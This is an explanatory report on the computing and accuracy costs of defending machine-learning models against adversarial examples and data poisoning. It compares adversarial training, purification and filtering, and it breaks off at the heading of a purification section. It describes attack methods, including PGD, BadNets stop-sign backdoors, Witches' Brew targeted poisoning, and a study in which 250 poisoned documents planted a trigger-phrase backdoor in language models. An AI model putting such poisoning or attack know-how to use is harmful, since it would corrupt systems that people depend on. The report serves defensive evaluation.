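# The cost-effectiveness of defences against data poisoning and adversarial examples

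## The attacks, the defences and how their costs are counted

A machine-learning model learns a task from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. An image classifier, for instance, starts with millions of arbitrary numbers, called parameters, and training adjusts them until the model's answers match the labels on a large set of photographs. An attacker who wants such a model to give wrong answers can alter an input to the finished model, creating an adversarial example, or alter the data from which the model will learn, which is called data poisoning.

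Researchers demonstrated adversarial examples against spam filters in 2004 and poisoning against worm-detection software in 2006, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the field published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). There are many defences, and they differ enormously in the resources they need, which are a poor guide to how well they work. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) attacked nine defences in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*. The slowest took 518 times as long to run as the underlying model and classified 3.7% of attacked images correctly.

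### Adversarial examples

The best-known adversarial example is a photograph of a panda. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) shifted every pixel by the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record, far too little for a person to see. GoogLeNet, an image classifier of the time, labelled the original correctly. It labelled the altered copy a gibbon, according to the caption in the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), which reprints the picture.

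Goodfellow and colleagues explained why such a small change matters using only a weighted sum. Suppose a model multiplies each of *n* input numbers by a weight of average size *m* and adds up the results. An attacker who moves every input by ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, changes the sum by ε*mn*. A colour photograph 224 pixels square holds about 150,000 numbers, so changes too small to see add up to a large change in the sum. Random noise of the same size does far less harm because its effects mostly cancel.

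### Data poisoning

Data poisoning means planting altered examples in the training data so that the trained model misbehaves. It comes in several forms, and a defence that works against one may do nothing against another.

In backdoor poisoning, the attacker alters the training data so that the model responds to a trigger, a mark that the attacker can later add to any input. For *BadNets* (2017), Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg took photographs of stop signs, pasted in a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note, relabelled the signs as speed-limit signs and added them to the training set of a traffic-sign detector. The detector then classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on ordinary images was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a detector trained on clean data, so it would have passed a routine accuracy check. Checking each class separately might have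 raised suspicion, because accuracy on speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 82.9%. The researchers also photographed a real stop sign with a Post-it note stuck on it, and the detector classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

In targeted poisoning, the attacker chooses one input in advance and alters training images so that the model will get that input wrong. The input itself is left unchanged, with no trigger added. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) did this in *Witches' Brew* to models trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs. They altered 0.1% of the images, changing no pixel by more than 8 of the 255 brightness levels, and left every label correct. In their illustration, the altered images show labradors, and the newly trained model misclassifies one chosen photograph of an otter.

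The method uses the gradient, the direction in which training moves the model's parameters at each step. The attacker first works out which direction would teach a model that the otter is a labrador, then makes invisible changes to the labrador photographs until training on them pushes the parameters the same way. When the victim trains a model as usual on these correctly labelled photographs, the model learns to classify the otter as a labrador.

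Availability poisoning aims to make the data useless for training. Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Unlearnable Examples*, added noise to each training image that drives the model's error on that image almost to zero, so training has almost nothing to correct. They applied it to all of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, again changing pixels by at most 8 brightness levels. The accuracy of ResNet-18, a common small classifier, on clean test images fell from 94.77% to 19.93%, where blind guessing would score 10%. The "attacker" here has a legitimate aim, since the noise is meant for people who want to keep their photographs out of other people's training sets.

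Experiments with partial availability poisoning show how much accuracy a defender could recover by removing the poisoned data. *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) reports that a CIFAR-10 model reached 95.12% accuracy when trained on clean data, 28.12% when every training image carried the poisoning noise, and 69.68% when half did. Training on the clean half alone gave 91.16%. A defender who could identify and remove the altered half would therefore gain about 21 points and end up only four below the model trained on fully clean data. Vassilev and colleagues note that availability poisoning is usually easy to detect because it lowers overall accuracy, but by then the defender has already paid for the training run.

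### How to state the strength of an attack

Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a model still classifies correctly under attack. It means little unless we know which attack was used, and several quantities describe an attack.

The perturbation budget, ε, is the most that an attacker may change any pixel. With ε = 8/255, a pixel of brightness 100 may become anything from 92 to 108. (Papers call this an ℓ∞ bound; an ℓ2 bound instead limits the combined size of all the changes.) Researchers set the budget for convenience, and real attackers need not keep to it. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages, which found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 images that the detector had marked as uncertain. Attackers had cropped, masked or blurred the images. Such changes exceed a budget of 8/255, so a defence tuned to that budget gives no assurance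 against them.

For poisoning, the usual measure is the poison rate, the share of the training set that the attacker has altered. According to Branch, Pooladzandi and colleagues (2025), in *PUREVQ-GAN*, work on images often assumes a rate of 1% and pixel changes of at most 8/255 or 16/255. For language models, the rate can be misleading. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and mixed in a fixed number of documents that link a trigger phrase to gibberish. A hundred documents failed to plant the backdoor, but 250 succeeded at every model size. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest's. A defence tested only down to a poison rate of 0.1% may therefore never have been tested against attacks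 that work at much lower rates, and for large models the number of poisoned documents is a more useful measure.

The attacker's knowledge also makes a large difference. A white-box attacker knows the model and its defence in full, while a black-box attacker can only send inputs and see the outputs. A grey-box attacker is somewhere in between, and might know a model's design but not its parameters. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the particular defence. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) reports a CIFAR-10 model that was 46% accurate against the strongest white-box attacks they tried and more than 64% accurate against black-box ones. Secrecy probably isn't a durable defence, even though this gap makes it look like an inexpensive one, because Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box attacks typically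 succeed with fewer than 1,000 queries, which any paying customer could send.

The description should also include the number of attempts. If a single attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, then *n* attempts succeed at least once with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. An attack with a 1% chance of success per attempt therefore has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in a hundred attempts. This is only a rough guide because real attempts are rarely independent, but readers always need to know whether an attack success rate refers to one attempt or to the best of many.

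Finally, attacks differ in how much compute they need. Geiping and colleagues estimated that MetaPoison, an earlier method of targeted poisoning, needed computation equal to 8,893 epochs of training (an epoch is one pass through the training set). Their own method needed about one, given a trained model to start from. Anyone who had accepted the risk because the attack took too much computation would have had to reassess it.

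### Projected gradient descent

Most figures for robust accuracy on images rest on projected gradient descent (PGD) or a relative of it. The attack starts from a random point within the budget and repeats one small step:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\right)$$

- $x$ is the original image, $x^t$ the altered image after $t$ steps, and $y$ the correct label.
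- $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, which the attack leaves alone.
- $L$ is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets further from $y$.
- $\nabla_x L$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. For each pixel it gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that pixel became brighter.
- $\mathrm{sgn}$ keeps only the sign, so each pixel moves up or down by the same amount, the step size $\alpha$.
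- $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of allowed changes, here all those within ε, and $\Pi$ is the projection: it moves any pixel that has left the allowed range back to the nearest allowed value.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, use typical settings for training, with ten steps of 2/255 within a budget of 8/255. A pixel that starts at its original value and moves in the same direction each time reaches the limit after four steps. The projection then holds it there, but it can move back during the remaining steps if the gradient changes sign as the other pixels change. Projected gradient descent increases the loss, despite its name, because it performs descent on the negative of the loss. A single step of size ε from the original image gives the fast gradient sign method, the attack used in the panda example.

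Each step of projected gradient descent (PGD) needs one forward pass, in which the model processes the image, and one backward pass, which computes the gradient. The attacker's computation therefore grows in proportion to the number of steps and restarts from new random points. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD 100,000 times on each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better.

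The conjecture depends on the gradient being informative. Some defences add randomness or include steps through which no useful gradient passes. Plain PGD can fail against these defences even though the model is as vulnerable as before. A better attack may succeed on an image where PGD fails, so measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true value. Researchers therefore commonly report results under AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that includes improved versions of PGD, and also test unusual defences with adaptive attacks.

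### The families of defence

The defences differ in how they work and, more usefully for a buyer, in when the bill arrives.

- Adversarial training makes adversarial examples afresh during training and teaches the model their correct labels. The cost falls on training, where each step takes about nine times the usual arithmetic in the set-up of Bartoldson and colleagues, and a query then costs what it would on any model of that size.
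- Purification passes an input through a generative model, often a diffusion model, which makes or restores images by removing noise in steps and can remove the attacker's changes with it. The cost falls on every query, plus the training of the generative model if no public one will do.
- Compression, such as saving an image as a JPEG, discards fine detail in the hope that the attacker's changes go too. It costs a little computation on every query, and some clean accuracy, the share of unattacked inputs that the model gets right.
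- A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack within a stated limit can change the output. Randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes the most common answer, puts the cost on every query, while certified defences against poisoning often train a separate model on each slice of the data and so add to training and queries alike.
- Dataset cleaning looks for suspect training examples and removes or purifies them before the model learns from them. The cost falls on the dataset, comes round again with each new dataset, and includes any good examples thrown out by mistake.
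- Defences for language models either train the model to refuse malicious instructions or place a second model in front of it or behind it to screen the text. Training costs money once per model, and screening costs money on every query.

These assignments are only a first approximation, because the same defence can be assigned differently depending on how an engineer builds it. A paper's description of a defence as "training-time" or "test-time" does not give enough detail to decide. Branch and colleagues, for example, purify each batch of images as the classifier trains on it, and also purify every image that the finished classifier receives. A training run of 100 epochs therefore purifies every training image 100 times. If the purifier gives the same output each time and no random cropping or flipping comes before it, an engineer could instead purify the dataset once and save the result,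 which would require some storage.

### Adding up the cost

The sum worth computing is what the defence adds to the cost of running the same system without it:

$$C = F + dD + qQ + v\Delta Q$$

*F* is the one-off cost of engineering, tuning, and training any purifier or filter that will serve many models. *D* is the number of datasets over the period, and *d* is the extra cost for each. Retraining a model on fresh data counts as another dataset, so the extra cost of adversarial training normally belongs in *d*. *Q* is the number of queries, and *q* is the extra cost of each one. *Q* includes the harmless majority of queries because the defender cannot tell in advance which ones need protection.

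The last term is the cost of lost clean accuracy. If Δ is the drop in clean accuracy, written as a fraction, and *v* is the average cost of one additional wrong answer, the defence costs *v*Δ per query even if no one attacks. Papers report Δ but not *v*. For a photo-sorting app *v* may be a fraction of a cent, and for a medical or industrial system it may be many dollars, so this term can easily exceed the total cost of computing. Where the lost accuracy falls mostly on one class, as it did for speed-limit signs in the backdoored detector, *v* should be the cost of errors on that class.

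The amortised cost per query is the one-off and per-dataset costs divided by the number of queries. A $20,000 training bill comes to two cents a query over a million queries and 0.02 cents over a hundred million. High query volume therefore favours defences whose costs are mostly up front. It can also justify spending more on training to make each query cheaper. Bartoldson and colleagues predict that halving the size of an adversarially trained model, and training it on more data to compensate, adds only about 10% to the training compute. Each query then runs through half as many parameters.

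### The units of cost

Money is the natural unit for the formula, but papers rarely report it. They give one or more technical measures, each of which omits some costs.

FLOPs, the number of arithmetic operations that a computation takes, do not depend on the hardware, which makes them the fairest basis for comparing methods from different laboratories. A handy yardstick is the forward pass. A backward pass that updates the parameters takes about twice the arithmetic of a forward pass, so an ordinary training step costs about three. What a FLOP count leaves out is how well the work suits the machine. Two computations with equal FLOPs can differ several-fold in running time if one of them spends most of its time moving data around, or has to finish each small step before starting the next. (FLOPs with a small *s* are an amount of work; FLOPS usually means operations per second, a speed.)

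Wall-clock time includes all of that, and multiplying it by the hourly price of a rented machine gives the cost in money. However, times measured on different systems are hard to compare. Croce and colleagues reduce the dependence on hardware by reporting each defence's running time as a multiple of the undefended model's, but they warn that this ratio still varies with the classifier's architecture, the machines and the quality of the code.

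Latency is the time between a query and its answer. A server that processes 100 images together in one second averages a hundredth of a second per image, yet each user waits the full second. Adding machines increases the number of images processed per second but does little to shorten the wait, particularly when a purifier has to run its steps in order. The wait may rule out an otherwise affordable defence for a car's camera, but it hardly matters for a batch of photographs processed overnight.

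Memory is mostly a threshold, because a purifier has to fit in memory alongside the classifier, and the owner needs a bigger machine if they don't both fit. Memory use doesn't measure how long the computation takes. Energy, which is power multiplied by time, matters for the electricity bill and for battery-powered devices, but it omits the purchase price of the hardware and varies from chip to chip for the same number of FLOPs.

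Attackers can also try to raise recurring costs. Vassilev and colleagues list energy-latency attacks, in which someone with only query access sends inputs that make a model slow and expensive to run. A defence that works longer on suspicious inputs seems to give these attackers another way to raise costs, so its worst-case cost per query is worth knowing as well as the average.

### A worked example

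Suppose a company wants to protect one image classifier and is choosing between two defences that stop the same attacks equally well. The figures are invented. Adversarial training adds $20,000 to the cost of training and nothing to the cost of a query, and lowers clean accuracy by 4 percentage points. A purifier costs $500 to set up and $0.002 per query, and lowers clean accuracy by 1 percentage point. A wrong answer costs the company one cent on average.

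Adversarial training then costs $20,000 plus $0.0004 per query, all of the latter from lost accuracy. The purifier costs $500 plus $0.0021 per query.

| Queries | Adversarial training | Purifier |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | $20,400 | $2,600 |
| 10 million | $24,000 | $21,500 |
| 100 million | $60,000 | $210,500 |

The lines cross at about 11.5 million queries, which is the difference in up-front cost, $19,500, divided by the difference in cost per query, $0.0017. The purifier is cheaper below that number, and adversarial training is cheaper above it.

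The break-even volume depends heavily on inputs that people tend to guess. If a wrong answer costs ten cents instead of one, the accuracy lost through adversarial training costs $0.004 per query, while the purifier costs $0.003 in total, so the purifier is cheaper at any volume. The threshold is an error cost of a little under seven cents. A company that retrains its model every quarter pays the $20,000 four times a year. If errors cost one cent, it would need about 47 million queries a year before adversarial training became cheaper.

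## Training a classifier on adversarial examples

Adversarial training, in which a model learns from freshly attacked images, is the most widely studied defence for image classifiers. Mądry and colleagues gave it its standard form, a minimum over the model's parameters of a maximum over the attacker's changes:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\; \max_{\delta_i\in\mathcal{S}} L\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)$$

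In the inner part, the attacker looks for the allowed change $\delta_i$ to each image $x_i$ that maximises the loss of the model $f_\theta$. In the outer part, the defender looks for the parameters $\theta$ that minimise the average of those worst losses over all $n$ training images. Ordinary training has only the outer part. Nobody can solve the inner part exactly for a large network, so in practice projected gradient descent (PGD) is used to approximate the solution for every image at every training step.

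### One training step

Many recent models use a variant of this loss called TRADES. Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, write it as

$$L\big(f_\theta(x),y\big) + \beta \max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} \mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x),\, f_\theta(x+\delta)\big)$$

The first term rewards correct answers on clean images. The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, so the second term rewards giving the same answer before and after the attack. A larger β puts more weight on robustness and usually reduces accuracy on clean images.

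In a training step with this loss, the model first classifies a batch of clean images. The attack adds a small random change to each image and then takes ten PGD steps, each of which moves the model's predictions further from its predictions on the clean images. The model classifies both versions, and a backward pass updates the parameters. The attacked images were made using the old parameters, so they are now out of date and the next batch needs a new attack.

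Bartoldson and colleagues counted the arithmetic in units of one forward pass:

| Part of the step | Forward passes |
|---|---|
| Classifying the clean images | 1 |
| Ten attack steps, each one forward and one backward pass | 20 |
| Classifying clean and attacked images for the loss | 2 |
| Backward pass through both, to update the parameters | 4 |
| Total | 27 |

An ordinary training step takes about as much compute as three forward passes, so the 27 needed with a ten-step attack is nine times as much. A full backward pass computes two gradients at each layer, one for the layer's input and one for its parameters. The backward passes inside the attack take less compute because they need only the first. By the same count, a training step with a *K*-step attack takes the equivalent of 2*K* + 7 forward passes, so cutting the attack from ten steps to five reduces the total from 27 to 17. Without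 the TRADES terms, a training step with a ten-step attack takes 23.

### Why the defender's problem is harder

Attackers have broken many published defences with small changes to existing attacks. In *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, Marro and Lombardi (2023) argue that part of the reason is mathematical. Their theorems concern ReLU networks, which are built from additions, multiplications by constants and a function that replaces negative numbers with zero.

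To attack such a network, an attacker has to determine whether any change within the budget alters the output. Marro and Lombardi proved that this problem is NP-complete. A proposed change is easy to check, but finding one is, in the worst case, as hard as any problem whose answers are easy to check. The proof uses the fact that a ReLU network can compute any logical formula, so a method that always found adversarial examples when they existed could also solve logic problems known to be NP-complete.

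Training a robust network requires finding out whether any parameters exist for which no change within the budget alters the output. Even checking proposed parameters is hard, because it means proving that no attack works. Marro and Lombardi proved that this problem is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, even if the network has to be robust on only one image. Σ₂ᵖ is the class of problems whose proposed solutions could be checked quickly by a machine that answers any NP question in a single step. Most complexity theorists expect it to be strictly harder than NP.

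These statements are about the worst case, so a buyer can't use them to estimate what a particular defence will cost. Attacking is NP-hard but usually easy in practice. On networks small enough to compute the smallest successful change exactly, Marro and Lombardi found that a pool of seven ordinary attacks overestimated it by only 2% to 5% on average. They conjecture, but did not prove, that defence is also harder than attack in practice, which fits the record of broken defences.

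The theorem also covers only defences applied during training. Marro and Lombardi describe a checker, Counter-Attack, which runs an attack on each incoming input and flags the input if the attack succeeds. If that attack is exact, the asymmetry reverses, because running the defence is NP-hard and defeating it is Σ₂ᵖ-hard. However, this replaces a one-off computation in training with one that recurs on every query.

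### Cheaper attacks during training

Twenty of the 27 forward passes are used to generate the attack, so that is the obvious step to make more efficient. "Free" adversarial training does this by using each backward pass both to update the parameters and to improve the attack, since the pass can also supply the gradient for the image with little extra computation. The method trains on the same batch several times in a row. With eight repeats and an eighth as many epochs, the total computation is close to that of ordinary training.

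The saving reduces robustness somewhat. On RobustBench, a public leaderboard that ranks models mainly by their accuracy under AutoAttack, the original free model has 41.47% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 44.04% for Mądry and colleagues' model, which has the same architecture. One likely reason is that each attack in the free method uses a gradient from slightly older parameters.

Single-step training replaces the ten small steps with one large one. With the simpler loss, a training step takes as much compute as five forward passes instead of 23. *Fast is better than free* popularised the method. Its RobustBench entry has 43.21% robust accuracy, less than one percentage point below Mądry and colleagues' model, and uses a smaller network.

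Single-step adversarial training can fail suddenly, which is known as catastrophic overfitting. According to *SORA* (2026), robustness to multi-step attacks falls to zero within a few epochs, while robustness to the single-step attack rises rapidly. A single-step attack works only if the gradient at the starting point predicts the loss well across the whole perturbation budget. During the collapse, the model learns to distort the loss surface so that one large step no longer finds a harmful perturbation, but several small steps still do. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) distinguishes this from robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy declines gradually.

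The collapsed model still does well against the attack used in training, and *FastAT Benchmark* (2026) notes that clean accuracy stays high throughout. An engineer who checks only these two measures will miss the collapse. A short PGD test on held-out images after every epoch reveals it and lets the engineer keep the last version saved before it.

*SORA* groups the remedies by what they change. Some add randomness, at first by starting the attack from a random point. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026) describes a later version, N-FGSM, which uses stronger noise and does not clip the result to the budget. Others adjust the step size for each image or start each attack from changes that worked earlier in training.

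The best of these methods now come very close to multi-step training, at least on small networks. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) adds a guard to a single-step method that collapsed in about half its runs. With the guard, none of four runs on CIFAR-10 collapsed, and a ResNet-18 averaged 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack. Under a second strong attack, it was within 0.1 points of a multi-step method. Without the guard, four runs would all avoid collapse by luck about one time in sixteen, so the evidence that it prevents collapse is encouraging but thin. The guard also needed different settings on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, so a buyer should expect to pay for some tuning.

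An unreliable method can still save compute if someone checks the result. A plain single-step method that collapsed half the time would need two runs on average. That is effectively ten forward passes per training step, which is still less than half of 23.

Starting from a pretrained model seems to reduce the risk. In *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (2025), single-step training of a ResNet-50 from scratch collapsed at a budget of 8 brightness levels. Fine-tuning a small part of a pretrained Swin transformer, another type of image model, stayed stable at budgets up to about 16 or 24, depending on which parameters the researchers trained. The two experiments used different architectures, so pretraining may not fully explain the difference.

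### Smaller models and more synthetic images

Another way to save is to divide the training budget better. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, and the leading methods add millions of synthetic ones made by generative models. Bartoldson and colleagues measured how robustness depends on model size and on the number and quality of the images. They trained eight WideResNets, a family of convolutional networks, with 6 million to 316 million parameters, on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images.

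The images came from seven versions of three generators. The researchers measured image quality by Fréchet inception distance (FID), a statistical distance between generated and real images that would be zero for a perfect generator. The versions had FIDs from 35.54 to 1.65. With rare exceptions, a model trained on each image only once, so that the results would show the value of new data.

They then fitted this formula for the loss on attacked test images:

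$$L = \frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}} + \frac{B'}{D^{0.23}} + E'$$

$$B' = 9.89\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{-0.28} \qquad E' = 0.48\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{0.16}$$

*N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training images. The first term shrinks as the model grows, and the second shrinks as the dataset grows. *E*′ is a minimum that increasing *N* or *D* cannot lower, though using better images can lower it.

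A training run takes about 7,822 × *N* × *D* FLOPs. The usual estimate for a language model is 6 × *N* × *D*, where *D* counts words or word fragments. The attack accounts for a factor of nine in the difference. Most of the rest is because a convolutional network applies each parameter at many positions in an image.

The two formulas together give the best split of any budget between model size and data. With good synthetic data, a tenfold increase in budget is best used to make the model about three times as large and the dataset about 3.3 times as large. By this standard, the earlier record-holder, a 2023 model by Wang and colleagues with 267 million parameters, was too large for the amount of data it was trained on.

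Bartoldson and colleagues tested the prediction by using the same compute to train a 79-million-parameter model on more images. Its AutoAttack accuracy was 71.59%, compared with 70.69% for the earlier record. They could match the earlier record with 20% fewer training FLOPs. A busy service would benefit more from the smaller model size than from this training saving, because each query needs about 70% less arithmetic for as long as the model is in use.

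Shrinking the model has limits. The smallest networks did worse than the formula predicts when trained on very large datasets, and the researchers excluded those runs when fitting it. The method also needs a good generator for the buyer's own kind of image. Debenedetti and colleagues did not count the cost of generating images, reasoning that it is small and that many training runs can share the same images. That reasoning is less safe for a buyer who needs hundreds of millions of new images for one model.

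### The price of the record

Bartoldson and colleagues' largest model, WideResNet-94-16, has 366 million parameters. They trained it on 500 million images, drawn from 300 million different synthetic images and some real photographs. Its accuracy was 73.71% under AutoAttack and 93.68% on clean images. The formula for training compute gives about 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOPs. That is roughly seven times the compute used for the previous record, and robust accuracy rose by three points.

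At the chip speed that Bartoldson and colleagues assume in their estimates, the run would take about 940 hours on one H100, a common data-centre chip. If a real run achieves 40% of that speed and the chip rents for $3 an hour, it would cost about $7,000. The whole study, with its 238 training runs, used more than 10²² FLOPs, which would cost around $50,000 on the same assumptions. The second figure is a better guide for anyone who has to find good settings as well as run the final training. That figure is for images only 32 pixels square, and training on larger photographs costs much more.

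Further progress by the same route looks very expensive. Under the formula, the record model's loss is about 0.70, of which 0.56 is the floor. Bartoldson and colleagues also give a rule for converting loss into accuracy, which can be used to convert the floor into a ceiling on robustness. The ceiling is about 76% with a mediocre generator (FID 6.79), about 84% with the best generator they used, and about 90% with perfect synthetic data. A second formula they fitted gives about 87% for perfect data. No model they trained came near these values, so the ceilings are long extrapolations, but they are well below 100% under both formulas.

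They estimate that reaching human performance would require about 10³⁰ FLOPs, even with unlimited perfect data. That much computation would take 3,000 years on 25,000 of today's large chips and cost about $5 trillion at the prices assumed above.

Human performance on this test is only about 90%. Three members of the research group looked at the 2,629 test images that the record model misclassified after AutoAttack altered them. Assuming they would have classified all the other images correctly, their average accuracy was 90.46%. The researchers judged 727 of the attacked images invalid because they no longer clearly showed the labelled object. Some clearly showed a different one, such as a horse that now looked like a dog. Without the invalid images, the record model's robust accuracy would be 79.49%. Three people is a small sample, but the result suggests that part of the shortfall in robustness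 comes from flaws in the test, which spending more on defences can't fix.

Debenedetti and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion about compute a few months earlier, after studying 320 adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models. They found that the best AutoAttack accuracy grew in proportion to FLOPs raised to the power 0.01, so ten times the compute would raise a model's accuracy from 60% to about 61.4%. Electricity use grew in proportion to FLOPs raised to the power 0.95, so the same increase in compute would multiply the electricity bill by nearly nine.

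Debenedetti and colleagues' estimate is more pessimistic than Bartoldson and colleagues' results, in which seven times the compute added two points at a higher level of accuracy. This is probably because Debenedetti and colleagues used at most one million synthetic images, and they found that compute helped more with synthetic data than without. They also trained a model to predict robustness from the training settings. The most useful predictors were whether synthetic data was used, the choice of loss and the size of the model. The number of attack steps, which they varied from one to ten, was not among them. This is another reason to doubt that ten steps are always worth the extra compute.

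Buyers should also allow for the possibility that they won't match a published figure. Debenedetti and colleagues rebuilt one leading method from its paper and code and got 59.92%, while the original paper reported 63.58%. They checked their work carefully but could not find the cause. According to their fitted curve, closing a gap of that size would take several hundred times the compute.

### Who leads now

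Bartoldson and colleagues' model is still first on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) also ranked it first in June 2026. The ranking needs care because it uses a standard attack, AutoAttack, and a defence can score lower under an attack adapted to it. The second entry, MeanSparse, adds a low-compute filtering operation inside the same model. It scores 75.28% under AutoAttack but 73.10% under an adaptive attack that accounts for the added operation, which is below the score of the model without it.

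At least one published result is higher than the top entry on the leaderboard, where it does not appear. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) trained a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and learns how they relate. Its accuracy was 74.97% under AutoAttack and 95.76% on clean images. They compared the first figure with the older record of 71.07%.

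RobustBench doesn't list compute, so those figures have to come from the papers. Wu and colleagues trained for 10,000 epochs of 50,000 images each, or 500 million images in total, the same number as Bartoldson and colleagues used. At the speed they report, that would take about 43 hours on a TPU v4-256, a large block of Google's AI hardware. Their smaller transformer was more efficient, reaching 71.31% after a fifth as many epochs, with little more than half the arithmetic per query of the older WideResNet-70-16.

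Harder datasets are much further from being solved. On CIFAR-100, the best entry on RobustBench has 42.66% robust accuracy and 75.22% clean accuracy. Wu and colleagues report 44.07% robust accuracy and 82.45% clean accuracy.

### Adding noise and a filter

In *A combination of noise and bilateral filters achieve supralinear and scalable adversarial robustness*, presented at the CVPR conference in 2026, Stalder, Grewe and colleagues combine adversarial training with two operations that need very little computation. They add random noise to each image and then smooth it repeatedly with a bilateral filter. This filter averages each pixel with its neighbours but gives little weight to neighbours of a different colour, so it removes fine texture and keeps edges.

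One argument for combining noise with filtering is that they stop different attacks. Noise moves the image in a random direction, which defeats an attack that works only in a narrow region. Filtering shrinks small changes, which defeats an attack that needs nearly the whole perturbation budget. On a small network without adversarial training, under an attack designed for random defences, accuracy was 0.2% with no defence, 1.2% with the filter, 12.0% with noise and 18.9% with both. The combined gain is larger than the two separate gains added together, but the combination is still a weak defence without adversarial training.

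The filter is much stronger when combined with adversarial training. Stalder and colleagues' largest model, WideResNet-82-12, reached 74.32% accuracy under AutoAttack, 0.6 percentage points above Bartoldson and colleagues' record. They say that training it took about 35% of the FLOPs of the leading defence. But they also report that the model has about half as many parameters as the record-holder and trained on 30% as many images, which would make the figure about 15%. The filter adds less than 0.1% to the computation for each query.

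The robustness figure is less certain than the cost. The noise changes every time the model runs, which can make a standard attack less effective. Under a version of AutoAttack that averages over the randomness, accuracy falls to 73.00%, slightly below the record. Clean accuracy is 90.12%, compared with 93.68% for the record-holding model. Stalder and colleagues also suspect that the filter hides useful gradients from the attacker. The model seemed unusually robust to changes larger than 8/255, but most of that advantage disappeared under an attack they designed to get round the defence.

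Their smaller models have a clearer advantage over their own baselines. A WideResNet-28-10 scored 64.40% under AutoAttack without the noise and filter, and 70.9% with them under the version of AutoAttack that allows for randomness. But RobustBench lists a model with the same architecture and amount of synthetic training data at 67.31%, which would reduce the gain from 6.5 points to 3.6. Stalder and colleagues say they could not explain why their baselines fell short of published ones.

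Noise and filtering seem to bring a model close to the record at a small fraction of the training cost, though the model loses a few points of clean accuracy. That would be a good trade for most buyers if the defence withstands attacks by people other than its inventors. The result for the largest model comes from a single training run, which took about 20 days on eight graphics cards.

### Lost clean accuracy and unfamiliar attacks

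Papers on robust models usually report clean accuracy without reporting what an undefended model would have achieved. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) provides this comparison for 186 models on RobustBench. The figures here cover only the models for which Bunzel had the clean accuracy of an undefended model with the same architecture.

| Dataset and budget | Models | Average loss of clean accuracy |
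|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 41 | 7.9 points |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 10 | 14.0 points |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 30 | 8.5 points |

These averages include many old models, and the best recent ones lose less accuracy. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models average 93.65% accuracy on clean images, compared with about 95% or 96% for an undefended WideResNet. This comparison understates the loss, because many of the robust models trained on tens or hundreds of millions of synthetic images and the undefended networks did not. The best undefended CIFAR-10 model that Bunzel lists, of any architecture, reaches 99.5%.

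If each wrong answer costs one cent, an eight-point drop in clean accuracy costs $8,000 over ten million queries, slightly more than the estimated price of the record model's training run. A buyer should therefore be wary of cheaper training that lowers clean accuracy.

Robustness also depends on the kind of attack used in training. Stalder and colleagues tested a small model trained with a single-step attack that could change each pixel by up to 8/255. Its accuracy was 48.1% under a multi-step attack that also limited the change per pixel, and 58.6% under one that limited the combined size of all the changes. Accuracy was 20.9% under the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest combined change that causes an error. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports that the worst-case gap between attacks limited in different ways averaged 23.5 points across ten models.

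Protection against one kind of attack may therefore carry over to another, but this needs to be tested. Stalder and colleagues cite earlier work in which adversarial training made models more vulnerable to some attacks not included in the training. Adding a new type of attack to the training set adds the cost of another training run and does not address types that no one has thought of. The same limit applies when engineers use adversarial training against poisoned data or to make language models refuse malicious instructions.

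## Purifying inputs with a diffusion model

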